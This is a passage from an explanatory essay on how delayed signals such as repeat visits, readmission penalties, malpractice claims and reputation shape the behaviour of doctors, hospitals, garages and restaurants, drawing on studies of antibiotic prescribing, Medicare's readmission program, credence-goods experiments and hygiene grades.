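The doctor's freedom to choose the diagnosis complicates matters further. Let $b$ be the share of visits that end with a diagnosis for which antibiotics may be appropriate, $p_b$ the share of those visits with a prescription, and $p_v$ the share of the remaining, viral visits with one. The overall rate $a$ is then

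$$a = b\,p_b + (1-b)\,p_v$$

Wittman and colleagues' figures imply the following values:

| | $b$ | $p_b$ | $p_v$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practices | 19.0% | 81% | 17% | 28.9% |
| Virtual-only companies | 28.4% | 80% | 20% | 37.2% |

For the same diagnosis, the two groups of doctors prescribed antibiotics at similar rates. If the regular practices had diagnosed bacterial infections as often as the companies did, their antibiotic rate would have been about 35 percent, so the difference in diagnoses accounts for roughly 6 of the 8.3 percentage points. Either the companies saw more children with bacterial infections, or their doctors diagnosed such infections more readily. Diagnosis probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Wittman and colleagues still found less antibiotic prescribing at regular practices when they also matched visits on diagnosis.

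Evidence from urgent-care centers suggests that doctors differ in how they diagnose the same illnesses. In *Association of a Clinician’s Antibiotic-Prescribing Rate With Patients’ Future Likelihood*, Shi, Barnett and colleagues (2020) studied 232,256 visits to 736 centers, where patients generally see whoever is on duty. The patients of high and low prescribers were similar in age, sex, income and region, but the highest-prescribing quarter of clinicians at each center diagnosed sinusitis in 28.9 percent of patients, compared with 16.3 percent for the lowest-prescribing quarter. A check of whether prescriptions follow guidelines would miss most of this difference if it assumed that the recorded diagnoses were correct.

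Studies of adults fit less well with a strong effect of the doctor-patient relationship. *Quality Of Care For Acute Respiratory Infections During Direct-To-Consumer Telemedicine Visits* (Uscher-Pines, Ray and colleagues, 2018) compared 38,839 virtual-only visits by adults with matched primary-care and urgent-care visits and found clinically similar rates of antibiotic use in all three settings. A 2015 study that CIDRAP cites found rates of 58 percent for virtual-only visits and 55 percent at doctors' offices. If familiarity made doctors much more careful, adults should benefit as well. Children may differ because they cannot describe their symptoms and often have ear infections, which again suggests that the physical examination matters. Two effects could also cancel out in adults. Remote visits might reduce prescribing, as they seem to in children's regular practices, while doctors who don't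 know the patient prescribe somewhat more. Nobody has tested this in adults with a comparison like Wittman and colleagues'.

### When patients come back

A regular doctor may learn what happened after the visit, but those outcomes reveal undertreatment more readily than needless treatment. If the doctor withholds antibiotics and the child turns out to have a bacterial infection, the family returns with a sicker child and may sue for malpractice. If the doctor prescribes antibiotics for a virus, the child gets better within days, as would have happened anyway, and the prescription seems to have worked.

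Shi and colleagues found signs that patients draw this mistaken conclusion. In the year after the visit, patients who had happened to see a high prescriber made 5.6 more visits per 100 people for respiratory infections than those who had seen a low prescriber, an increase of about 9 percent. They also received 14.6 percent more antibiotics for these infections, mainly because they went to a doctor more often. Their spouses also received more. High prescribers' patients were no more likely to have a routine check-up, so a general liking for seeing doctors does not explain the extra visits. Some of those visits were to urgent-care centers, so returning patients rewarded clinics for the wrong treatment.

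Patients in regular care can also be less satisfied with a doctor who refuses them antibiotics. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review of the literature, reports lower satisfaction at practices with low prescribing rates. Refusal may lower satisfaction only among patients who hoped for antibiotics. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of outpatients with acute cough in several countries, found this pattern, although 95 percent of all patients were satisfied. The doctors were very poor at telling which patients were dissatisfied, so they might well prescribe antibiotics to avoid complaints that patients would not have made.

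Fear of losing patients could lead a regular doctor to prescribe antibiotics more readily than a doctor the patient sees once. Lam, Wun and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in antibiotic use between patients with and without a regular doctor*, surveyed 2,471 adults in Hong Kong by telephone. Of those with a regular doctor, 17.4 percent said they had used antibiotics for their last cold or similar infection, compared with 10.1 percent of those without one. Their odds of having used antibiotics were 1.76 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, education, income and use of private care. People with a regular doctor were no more likely to ask for antibiotics or expect them.

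Private doctors in Hong Kong charge for each visit, and patients can go to any of them. Lam and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that doctors may prescribe to keep their patients, much as the garage in the earlier example gained more from pleasing a customer who would bring future business. The researchers also did not ask about people's health, and those with a regular doctor may have been ill more often or more severely.

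One clear advantage of regular doctors is that they can wait before prescribing. Ray and colleagues describe "just-in-case" prescribing, in which a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis gives antibiotics for fear that the patient won't come back if things get worse. A doctor who can see the child again in a few days has less need to do this. The relationship then reduces needless prescriptions by making it less risky to wait, without anyone having to catch or punish the doctor for overprescribing. A service could provide part of this benefit without any personal bond if it kept good records and could arrange a prompt second visit.

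The 8-point gap between regular practices and virtual-only companies is the closest available estimate of the effect of a repeated relationship, but it probably overstates that effect. A regular practice also offers records, staffing and the option of an in-person visit, and the study of emergency doctors found a larger gap even though neither side of the comparison involved a regular doctor. For children, a reasonable range is from no effect to about 8 fewer antibiotic prescriptions per 100 visits, or up to about a fifth of the virtual-only rate. For adults, the studies suggest an effect close to zero, though the Hong Kong survey leaves open the possibility that repeated relationships increase prescribing where doctors compete for patients. Unmeasured differences between families could also hide a larger benefit, but none of these studies gives a reason to expect one.

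### Seeing the same doctor for years

Research on *continuity of care* looks at the relationship more directly. A common measure is the share of a patient's visits with the doctor they see most. Dineen, Engamba and colleagues (2025), in *Delivering relational continuity of care in light of recent GP contract changes*, distinguish this personal continuity from informational continuity, in which any doctor can read the patient's records. They link personal continuity to lower mortality and health-care costs. *Continuity of care in UK primary care*, a review of the British evidence, also reports lower mortality.

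The link between keeping the same doctor and lower mortality is valuable evidence because death is much harder to manipulate than a star rating, but it is only a correlation. People who become seriously ill often start seeing many different doctors, so declining health can reduce continuity of care. Patients who keep the same doctor for years may also lead more settled lives, which could itself lower their risk of death. Even where continuity does save lives, the reason may be that a doctor who knows a patient well notices a change early, which has little to do with resisting pressure to earn good ratings.

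Seeing the same doctor may also reduce the number of visits. In *Continuity of care increases productivity*, Kajaria-Montag, Freeman and Scholtes (2021) studied how long patients went before their next consultation. They estimate that demand for consultations would have fallen by 5.2 percent if every practice had matched the continuity of the top tenth of practices and had given priority to the patients who benefited most. In the study by Shi and colleagues, patients came back more often after seeing a doctor who prescribed freely, so frequent return visits are not a reliable sign of good care.

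## Hospitals and doctors: readmission penalties and malpractice claims

Hospital stays leave more evidence of what happens to patients later than ten-minute telemedicine visits do. Some patients return within weeks, some die and a few sue. Medicare, the American public insurer for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return too often. It also pays hospitals more for good results on patient surveys, so a hospital can gain or lose money based on both patients' opinions and what happens to them later.

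### Do satisfied patients do better?

The best-known evidence that more satisfied patients can have worse results comes from a national household survey. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used the answers of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. They answered four questions about how often doctors had listened, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care overall. Because the questions covered a whole year, the answers were less immediate than star ratings given straight after a visit.

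The most satisfied quarter of patients cost 8.8 percent more to treat in the following year than the least satisfied quarter, and their risk of death over an average of 3.9 years was 26 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 53 percent). These figures allow for age, income, insurance, reported health, chronic diseases and earlier use of care. Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors may keep patients happy by agreeing to tests and treatments that have little benefit and sometimes do harm.

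*Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission* (Boulding, Glickman and colleagues, 2011) compared up to 2,562 hospitals on patients' overall ratings, their willingness to recommend the hospital and their answers about how staff had prepared them to go home. Hospitals at the 75th percentile of satisfaction had 2 to 3 percent fewer readmissions within 30 days than those at the 25th, for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia alike. About a fifth of these patients were readmitted, so the difference was only around half a percentage point, but it was larger than the difference associated with following clinical guidelines.

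Both studies are observational, and each has a weakness that could produce its result. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, repeated the household study with 92,952 people and counted deaths within two years. When they adjusted only for characteristics such as age, income and education, the most satisfied quarter were no more likely to die than the least satisfied quarter. When they also adjusted for health, the most satisfied quarter had 57 percent higher odds of death. Jerant and colleagues take this as evidence that the satisfied patients weren't simply sicker, because if they had been, adjusting for health should have weakened the link between satisfaction and death.

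However, the health measures they added were people's own reports, and some people answer most questions more favorably than others. Suppose that reported health $R$ and satisfaction $S$ both include this tendency, $t$:

$$R = H + t, \qquad S = Q + t$$

where $H$ is true health and $Q$ the quality of care. Among people who report the same health, the more satisfied will tend to have a higher $t$ and therefore a lower $H$. They are sicker than their answers suggest, so they would die more often even if their care did no harm. Nobody measured $t$ in these studies, but this would explain why the link appeared only after the adjustment.

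Other results also count against overtreatment as the cause. In the original survey data, overall experience of care was linked to deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but not significantly to deaths that it could have. Jerant and colleagues found the link only in women, which they had not predicted. If Fenton and colleagues are right, patients who receive more needless care should also give higher ratings, but *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* reports no consistent pattern among patients of primary-care doctors. Perhaps telemedicine patients still give high ratings when they get antibiotics because patients value a prescription they hoped for more than an unnecessary blood test they never asked for.

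Patient surveys can be a poor test of whether satisfaction predicts readmission, because readmitted patients often answer after they have returned to hospital. *Does Patient Experience Predict 30-Day Readmission?* (Siddiqui, Berry and colleagues, 2018) examined ten years of surveys at one teaching hospital. Patients who returned did so after a median of 10 days but took a median of 33 days to answer the survey about their first stay, so 84 percent of them answered after they had been readmitted. These patients were less likely to say that doctors always listened (73 percent, against 79 percent of patients who did not return). Those who answered before returning were about as satisfied as everyone else, although there were only 746 of them.

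Being readmitted can therefore lower a rating that was supposed to predict readmission. This probably explains only a small part of Boulding and colleagues' result, because they relied mainly on overall ratings, which differed little in Siddiqui and colleagues' data. There, 73 percent of patients who answered after being readmitted gave the hospital a 9 or 10, compared with 76 percent of those who were not readmitted. If each readmitted patient is 3 percentage points less likely to give a top rating, a readmission rate 5 points higher would lower a hospital's share of top ratings by only about 0.15 points.

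Studies of individual patients give mixed results. HealthExec's *Higher satisfaction in care, communication reduces readmission rate* describes a study in which researchers interviewed 846 patients as they were leaving hospital, before a readmission could influence their answers. More satisfied patients were 39 percent less likely to return, although that figure probably refers to odds. But *Relationship between patient experience and hospital readmission*, which linked 1,746 survey answers to hospital records, found no significant link between patient experience and readmission in the next month.

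Watson, Marashi-Pour and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-reported experiences and outcomes following hospital care*, asked patients with chronic lung disease in New South Wales whether their treatment had helped. Of those who answered "not at all," 28 percent returned to hospital within 90 days, compared with 15 percent of those who answered "definitely." The question concerned the result of the treatment more than the staff's manner, which may be why the answers were more informative.

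Both original findings could be correct without satisfaction causing either of them. A patient's score depends a good deal on the patient, and Jerant and colleagues cite several studies in which patients' characteristics mattered more than doctors' did. A hospital's score averages over many patients, so cheerful and gloomy ones largely cancel out. The average is therefore more likely to reflect how well the hospital is run, which could also affect readmissions. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reviewed the wider literature in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* and found that better experiences generally went with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. The evidence that satisfying patients increases their risk of death is weak, but a good score doesn't show that any particular treatment was right.

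### How Medicare turned readmissions into a penalty

Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010, and it has cut Medicare payments to hospitals since October 2012. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the six groups of patients covered: those with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive lung disease, and those who have had heart bypass surgery or a planned hip or knee replacement. An unplanned readmission within 30 days counts whatever the cause, even if the patient goes to a different hospital.

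For each condition, statisticians estimate the expected number of readmissions, which is how many an average hospital would have had with the same patients. They then calculate an adjusted number for the actual hospital, which lies between its recorded number and the expected number. This reduces the effect of bad luck on small hospitals' results. The *excess readmission ratio* is the adjusted number divided by the expected number, so a ratio of 1.1 means 10 percent more readmissions than expected.

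Under the formula in eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, the official online text of the regulation, the cut is roughly:

$$\text{cut} = \min\left(0.03,\ \frac{m}{T}\sum_c B_c\, n_c \max(0,\ E_c - M_c)\right)$$

For condition $c$, $B_c$ is the basic payment for an admission, $n_c$ is the number of admissions and $E_c$ is the hospital's excess readmission ratio. $M_c$ is the median ratio among hospitals with a similar share of patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the insurance program for people on low incomes. Comparing similar hospitals reduces the unfairness of penalizing a hospital for its patients' poverty. $T$ is the total of the hospital's basic payments for all conditions, and $m$ is set to keep Medicare's overall savings the same as before it introduced these comparison groups. Medicare deducts the resulting percentage from its payment for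 every admission to the hospital for a year, including admissions for conditions the program doesn't track.

MedPAC's *Problems with the computation of HRRP penalties* (2018), by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, works through an example. A hospital treats 100 patients at $10,000 each and should have 20 readmissions. It has 24, which the adjustment reduces to 22. At the same $10,000 each, the two excess readmissions cost Medicare $20,000. But the formula applies the excess ratio to all 100 admissions. With $M_c$ and $m$ both equal to 1, the penalty is

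$$\left(\frac{22}{20} - 1\right) \times 100 \times \$10{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

The penalty is five times the cost of the excess readmissions because one patient in five is normally readmitted. For hip and knee replacements, which have a readmission rate of about 4 percent, it would be 25 times the cost. MedPAC supports the incentive but warns that such large multipliers may distort clinical decisions. The total penalty is capped at 3 percent of a hospital's basic payments. If those payments were $10 million, the $100,000 penalty would be a 1 percent cut.

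Most hospitals are penalized, because doing badly on one condition is enough. Medicare estimated penalties for 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, averaging 0.48 percent of their payments, according to the consulting firm Health Policy Alternatives (2026). A separate incentive program redistributes 2 percent of hospitals' basic payments, and patient surveys have a weight of one quarter in that program, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. About 0.5 percent of payments therefore depends on patients' opinions, while readmission penalties can reach 3 percent.

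From the 2027 fiscal year, the penalty uses two years of data instead of three. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), the program will also add patients treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals will receive two years of confidential reports before the sepsis results affect payments in the 2030 fiscal year. Those payments will depend on patients discharged between July 2026 and June 2028, so if a hospital discharges a sepsis patient prematurely in July 2026, the resulting payment cut will start in October 2029. Even with the shorter data period, the delay between a discharge and the payment cut ranges from over a year to more than three years.

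### How much of the fall in readmissions was real?

Readmissions started falling well before the first penalties. For pneumonia, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* reports no significant trend before Congress passed the law, then a fall of 0.052 percentage points a month from then until the first penalties. That adds up to about 1.6 points over roughly thirty months. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* gives a median readmission rate of 17.5 percent for roughly the same period. Once the penalties began, the fall slowed to 0.014 points a month. Readmissions for heart attacks and heart failure followed a similar pattern.

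Hospitals may have improved their discharge planning as soon as they knew that penalties were coming. They could also have improved their figures without helping patients. The expected number of readmissions depends on how ill patients appear in the hospital's billing records, so recording more of their existing illnesses raises it. In MedPAC's example, 24 patients are readmitted when 20 were expected, and the penalty is $100,000. If more thorough records raised the expected number to 21 while actual readmissions stayed at 24, and the adjustment still counted half the gap between the two, the adjusted number would be 22.5 and the penalty would fall to about $71,000.

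This recording effect seems to have been large. Ibrahim and colleagues (2017), whose study MedPAC discusses, compared hospitals in the program with exempt small rural hospitals and attributed 63 percent of the reduction in risk-adjusted readmissions to a rise in recorded severity. If the same share applied to pneumonia, the real fall before the penalties would have been about 0.6 points instead of 1.6.

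Higher recorded severity isn't necessarily gaming, however. MedPAC points out that a new payment system in 2008 had already given ordinary hospitals a reason to record more diagnoses. The rural hospitals had less reason, because Medicare reimbursed their costs. Ody and colleagues (2019, Health Affairs) found that a new electronic claim format, introduced around the time the program began, also made patients look sicker on paper by giving hospitals room to list more diagnoses. Both explanations suggest that much of the improvement was an artifact of measurement, but neither implies that hospitals recorded more diagnoses to escape the penalty.

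Observation stays raised a similar suspicion. A patient can spend a night in a hospital bed "under observation" and officially remain an outpatient, so returning for such a stay doesn't count as a readmission. These stays became more common after 2010, but that year Medicare also began paying private auditors 9 to 12.5 percent of whatever they recovered from improper claims, including claims for unnecessary admissions. Between 2010 and 2012, the value of denied claims rose from $60 million to $2.1 billion, observation stays rose by 14.1 percent and one-day admissions fell by 9.6 percent.

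MedPAC tested the two explanations by looking at which patients hospitals kept under observation. If hospitals were mainly hiding readmissions, observation stays should have grown fastest among patients recently discharged with one of the penalized conditions. But they grew at about the same rate after discharges for other conditions and among people who had not been in hospital at all, so the auditors were probably the main cause of the growth. Pressure from the auditors also led hospitals to admit fewer mild cases, so some of the rise in recorded severity may have been real.

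The program shows that a late signal can become misleading once money depends on it, though the evidence of deliberate gaming is weaker than the 63 percent figure suggests. Readmissions were probably harder to manipulate than student ratings, because a hospital can't stop patients from returning by being pleasant or lenient. But the penalty depends on how actual readmissions compare with expected ones, and hospitals supply the records used to calculate the expected number.

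### Did fewer readmissions mean more deaths?

A more serious concern is that hospitals might turn away patients who needed to come back. A patient who dies at home after being refused a bed does not count as a readmission, and neither does one who dies during the first stay. Leaving out deaths also affects comparisons between hospitals. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* examined readmissions within seven days, using 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals. The variance between hospitals was about four times as large when the measure also counted deaths in hospital. Medicare rewards low death rates through the separate incentive program, where death rates share the 2 percent with surveys and other measures.

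Wadhera and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2018 that deaths after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia patients after the program began, mainly among those who had not returned to hospital. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* supports part of this finding. Among White patients with heart failure, 8.56 percent died within 30 days of discharge before the program. Under the program, the rate was 0.67 percentage points higher than earlier trends predicted, which would be about one extra death for every 150 patients. Among Black patients with heart failure, the difference was 0.30 points and could easily be due to chance. Neither group had a significant increase for pneumonia.

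These comparisons assume that earlier trends would have continued without the program. If auditors were pushing milder cases out of the admission figures, the remaining patients would have been sicker, and more of them would have died even without the program. In the same data, heart failure readmissions fell by 1.55 points more among Black patients than among White patients within the same hospitals, without a larger rise in deaths, which is a small piece of evidence against harm.

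Researchers who found no harm often counted deaths differently. For pneumonia, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* reports that deaths after discharge were already rising by 0.005 points a month before the law, while deaths in hospital were falling twice as fast. The trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly afterwards. Some of the rise may therefore have been a change in where people died, for example because more chose hospice care at home. MedPAC avoided this problem by counting all deaths from admission until 30 days after discharge, and found no sign that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions had larger rises in deaths. Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) found a similar result when counting only deaths after discharge.

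The comparison between hospitals is more convincing than the national trends, because audits and the move towards hospice care affected hospitals in general. The program therefore probably did not cause a large increase in deaths. It could have caused a small increase among heart failure patients, and even that could outweigh the benefit of a modest fall in readmissions.

### Malpractice claims

Readmission penalties fall on hospitals, while a malpractice claim can single out one doctor. A patient who sues has to show that the care was negligent and caused an injury. In principle, this makes a claim a better-targeted delayed signal than a readmission for any cause, but few injured patients sue.

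In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed a large sample of hospital records from New York State in 1984 and judged which patients negligent care had injured. Localio and colleagues (1991) then matched the records to malpractice claims. Only a small percentage of the patients injured by negligence had filed a claim, and the reviewers found no negligent injury in most of the cases that led to claims. Many patients probably never learn that their injury was avoidable, since a complication of poor treatment can look much like a complication of the disease.

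In the first section's invented example, the chance of exposure had to reach about 0.11 to deter gaming. If only a few negligent injuries in a hundred lead to a claim, the loss from a claim would have to be much larger than the loss in that example to have the same effect. Most doctors lose less than court awards suggest, because liability insurance usually pays. A doctor who is sued still faces stress, lost time and a damaged reputation, and many doctors fear being sued far more than the odds seem to justify, which may deter some carelessness.

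Studdert and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors review closed claims from several insurers and found that cases also typically took years to resolve. They found the outcomes more accurate than the Harvard study had, since most claims that involved an injury from a medical error ended in payment and most of those without an error did not. The legal process therefore seems reasonably good at sorting the claims it receives, but it can't address injuries for which nobody files a claim.

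Whether an injured patient sues may depend on how the doctor behaved towards them. Levinson and colleagues (1997), in *Physician-Patient Communication*, recorded routine visits to primary-care doctors and surgeons, some of whom had faced repeated claims and some none. The primary-care doctors with no claims spent longer with patients, told them more about what to expect, laughed and joked more, and tended to ask for their opinions more often. There were no such differences among surgeons. The recordings were made after the claims, so being sued may have made some doctors more guarded.

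Hickson and colleagues (2002), in *Patient Complaints and Malpractice Risk*, studied unsolicited patient complaints about doctors in a large medical group. Doctors who attracted more complaints also faced more lawsuits, even after allowing for how much clinical work they did. Complaints arrive much sooner than lawsuits, so a hospital could speak to a doctor before anyone sues. But the link also means that two doctors who make the same mistake may face different risks, because a patient may forgive a doctor who listened and explained but sue one who was curt.

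If so, malpractice claims partly reward the same friendliness that brings good ratings, and a doctor can lower the risk of a lawsuit without becoming more competent. But friendliness can also improve care, because a doctor who listens may hear the symptom that changes the diagnosis, and a patient who understands the instructions is more likely to follow them. Cooper and colleagues (2017) found in JAMA Surgery that patients of surgeons with the most complaints had more complications after operations. Complaints, and perhaps claims, therefore partly reflect the quality of care as well as the doctor's manner.

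The closest thing to a test of whether the threat of lawsuits improves care comes from the American military. Active-duty personnel treated in military hospitals could not sue over negligent care, but their families in the same hospitals could, as could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups. They also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Doctors gave somewhat less intensive inpatient care to patients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse on the outcomes the study could measure.

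Frakes and Gruber describe their evidence as suggestive. Their comparison could miss rare injuries, and military hospitals have their own discipline and supervision, which may deter negligence without lawsuits. Still, the extra care doctors gave under threat of a lawsuit had no detectable benefit. As with antibiotics, doing too little is riskier for the doctor than doing too much, so a worried doctor may well order a needless scan, which many patients will be pleased to have.

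## Repair shops, restaurants and online sellers: returning customers and reputation

Customers who think a garage has cheated them take the car somewhere else next time and perhaps warn their friends, but they seldom sue. Many economists have argued that the fear of losing business this way can keep sellers honest with little help from courts or inspectors. It probably discourages bakers from selling stale bread, since any customer can taste the problem. A mechanic who recommends a new gearbox is harder to check, because the customer relies on the mechanic for both the diagnosis and the repair.

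Economists call such services *credence goods*, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes a buyer who can see the result but can't tell whether the service was the right one. For example, a driver knows that the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it. Sometimes the buyer can't even tell which service the seller provided. Bread, by contrast, is an *experience good*, because buyers learn its quality by eating it.

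Most expert advice is hard to assess even afterwards, because people consult a doctor or a stockbroker about questions they can't answer themselves. Dulleck and colleagues distinguish three ways for a seller to exploit this. A garage *overtreats* when it replaces parts that would have lasted for years, *undertreats* when its repair doesn't fix the fault, and *overcharges* when it bills for a new filter that it never fitted. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier, but surgeons may also recommend fewer needless operations to people who can question them.

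### Laboratory markets

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students act as buyers and sellers for 16 rounds, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round a buyer was equally likely to need a major or a minor treatment, and only the seller learned which. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. The major treatment cost the seller 6 points to provide, and the minor one cost 2. A seller who charged 8 points for the major treatment earned 2 by providing it and 6 by secretly providing the minor one. Buyers could also refuse to trade, which gave both sides 1.6 points.

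The researchers switched four conditions on and off in every combination, making 16 versions of the market. Under *liability*, sellers had to provide a sufficient treatment. Under *verifiability*, they could charge only for the treatment they had provided, as when a mechanic proves a repair by handing over the old part. Under *reputation*, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and under *competition* they could choose among all four sellers. The table gives results for seven versions. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

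| Version | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | impossible | 16% |
| Verifiability and reputation | 60% | 38% | impossible | 30% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 84% |

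Liability made by far the largest difference. Verifiability alone had no significant effect on trade or efficiency, and competition lowered prices and attracted buyers without improving their treatment. Reputation also attracted buyers and reduced overcharging, but sellers undertreated about as often as they did without it. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognise a seller may have made buyers too trusting. Reputation may have worked better alongside verifiability, where undertreatment was 38 percent instead of 60. The direct comparison was not statistically significant, although a regression using all the versions found an effect in the same direction.

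The experiment's design favored liability because its rules made undertreatment impossible. Real liability is much less consistent, since only a small share of injured patients sue. The experiment also tested a weak form of reputation. Buyers met each seller only about four times on average, knew nothing of other buyers' experiences and, when there was no competition, could not choose a seller they trusted. A buyer who needed only the minor treatment could not find out that the seller would have cheated on the major one.

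In earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, buyers always found out when they had received poor quality, and reputation had a large effect. Dulleck and colleagues think their own results may have been weaker because their buyers did not always find out. This explanation fits the inequality in the first section.

Reputation also discourages cheating only if sellers earn enough from returning customers. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed, even though sellers could build reputations in both cases. Once competition has pushed prices down, a seller earns little from each return visit and so loses little if cheating drives the customer away.

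### Undercover visits to garages

In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) sent a test car to garages to see whether the prospect of repeat business affected mechanics' behavior. In matched pairs of visits, undercover researchers posed either as one-time customers or as customers who might come back. Mechanics often recommended unnecessary work and often missed work the car needed, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly reduce either problem. In an earlier version of the study, summarised by Dulleck and colleagues, Schneider also found garages billing for parts and labor they had not provided.

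This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, because undercover visits are slow and expensive, so such studies tend to be small. It also tests only the prospect of a relationship, not an existing one. A stranger who seems likely to return is worth less to a garage than a family that has brought its cars there for ten years, and the mechanic may not believe the stranger will return.

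A mechanic who overlooks a fault gives up paid work, so many of the missed faults were probably due to haste or lack of skill. The hope of seeing a customer again may encourage a mechanic to look more carefully, but it can't make up for missing knowledge.

Rasch and Waibel found more evidence that reputation matters in Germany, using a national automobile association's regular checks of garages. Garages that cared little about their reputation or were in financial trouble had more incentive to overcharge, while competition and high competence reduced that incentive. The study compares existing garages, which may differ in other ways. Reputation may also restrain overcharging more easily than needless repairs, since customers can sometimes check a bill against the work done.

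Customers react strongly when they can see a result at once. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that motorists in California's vehicle emission inspections were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also depended on how often a garage failed other people's cars. This discourages garages from failing clean cars to sell repairs, but it could also encourage them to pass dirty cars, since the owner is pleased and the exhaust harms other people. Patients create a similar incentive when they return to doctors who prescribe antibiotics freely.

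### Restaurant kitchens

Diners can taste the food but usually can't inspect the kitchen. If they fall ill, they may blame something else they ate. Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, studied 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between 1995 and 1998. For most of that time, customers rarely saw the inspection scores and inspectors could not impose fines. From January 1998, inspectors issued letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows.

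Before inspectors began issuing grades for individual restaurants, chain restaurants scored about 3.7 points higher out of 100 than similar independent restaurants in the same city. A customer who has a bad experience at one branch may avoid the whole chain, so the chain has more to lose. A franchisee, who owns a single branch under the chain's name, bears only part of that loss. Company-owned Burger King branches averaged 87.0 points before the grades and franchised ones 82.1. Afterward, the averages were 94.0 and 94.1. Across all chains, the gap between company-owned and franchised branches was only about 0.6 points after adjustment, but it also disappeared once customers could see the grades.

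The evidence that repeat customers kept independent restaurants clean is weaker. Jin and Leslie expected lower hygiene scores in areas with more tourists, who seldom return. Scores were lower in areas with more recreation workers, as expected, but higher in areas with more hotel workers. Several other proxies for repeat business also showed the opposite of what they expected.

Their better test compared areas over time. The areas' hygiene rankings barely changed between the first two years, then changed a lot after the grades appeared. Jin and Leslie conclude that customers had known more about hygiene in some areas than in others, and that this had affected how clean restaurants were. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the grades made customers equally well informed everywhere and changed nothing else. Even if the conclusion is right, customers might have learned about hygiene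 from neighbors or local news rather than repeated visits.

Reputation also left a lot of room for improvement, since only about a quarter of restaurants met the standard for an A before the grades were introduced. The average score then rose from 76.8 to 89.6, although part of that rise came from a change in the scoring rules in 1997. Leslie and Jin (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, also reported fewer hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader challenged that result in 2019. They found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, and pointed to a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California shortly before the policy began. The grades raised scores, but it is doubtful whether they prevented much illness.

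Some customers tolerate poor hygiene even when they could know about it. An analysis of reviews of more than 9,700 Los Angeles restaurants, described in Food Safety News' *Does authenticity trump safety* (2014), found that customers were willing to overlook a poor health record at places they considered authentic.

Familiarity can also weaken an inspection. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee found that Florida inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than those who had been there before. They attribute the difference partly to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cares about, and partly to inspectors paying closer attention on a first visit. They ruled out inspectors becoming too friendly with the restaurants as an explanation.

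### How an honest mechanic can lose every customer

Someone who returns to a garage often enough may eventually suspect that it recommends too much work, as Iowa State University's *The economics of the automotive repair trade* points out. This can take a long time. Suppose an honest garage recommends extra work on 30 percent of visits and a dishonest one on 60 percent, and a driver at first thinks the two equally likely. Each recommendation doubles the odds that the garage is dishonest, and each visit without one multiplies the odds by 4/7. At a dishonest garage, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

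$$0.6\ln 2 + 0.4\ln\tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.19$$

per visit. To reach odds of ten to one, whose logarithm is about 2.3, the driver needs around twelve visits. At one visit a year, the driver may well have sold the car by then. Twelve customers who compared notes could learn as much in a week.

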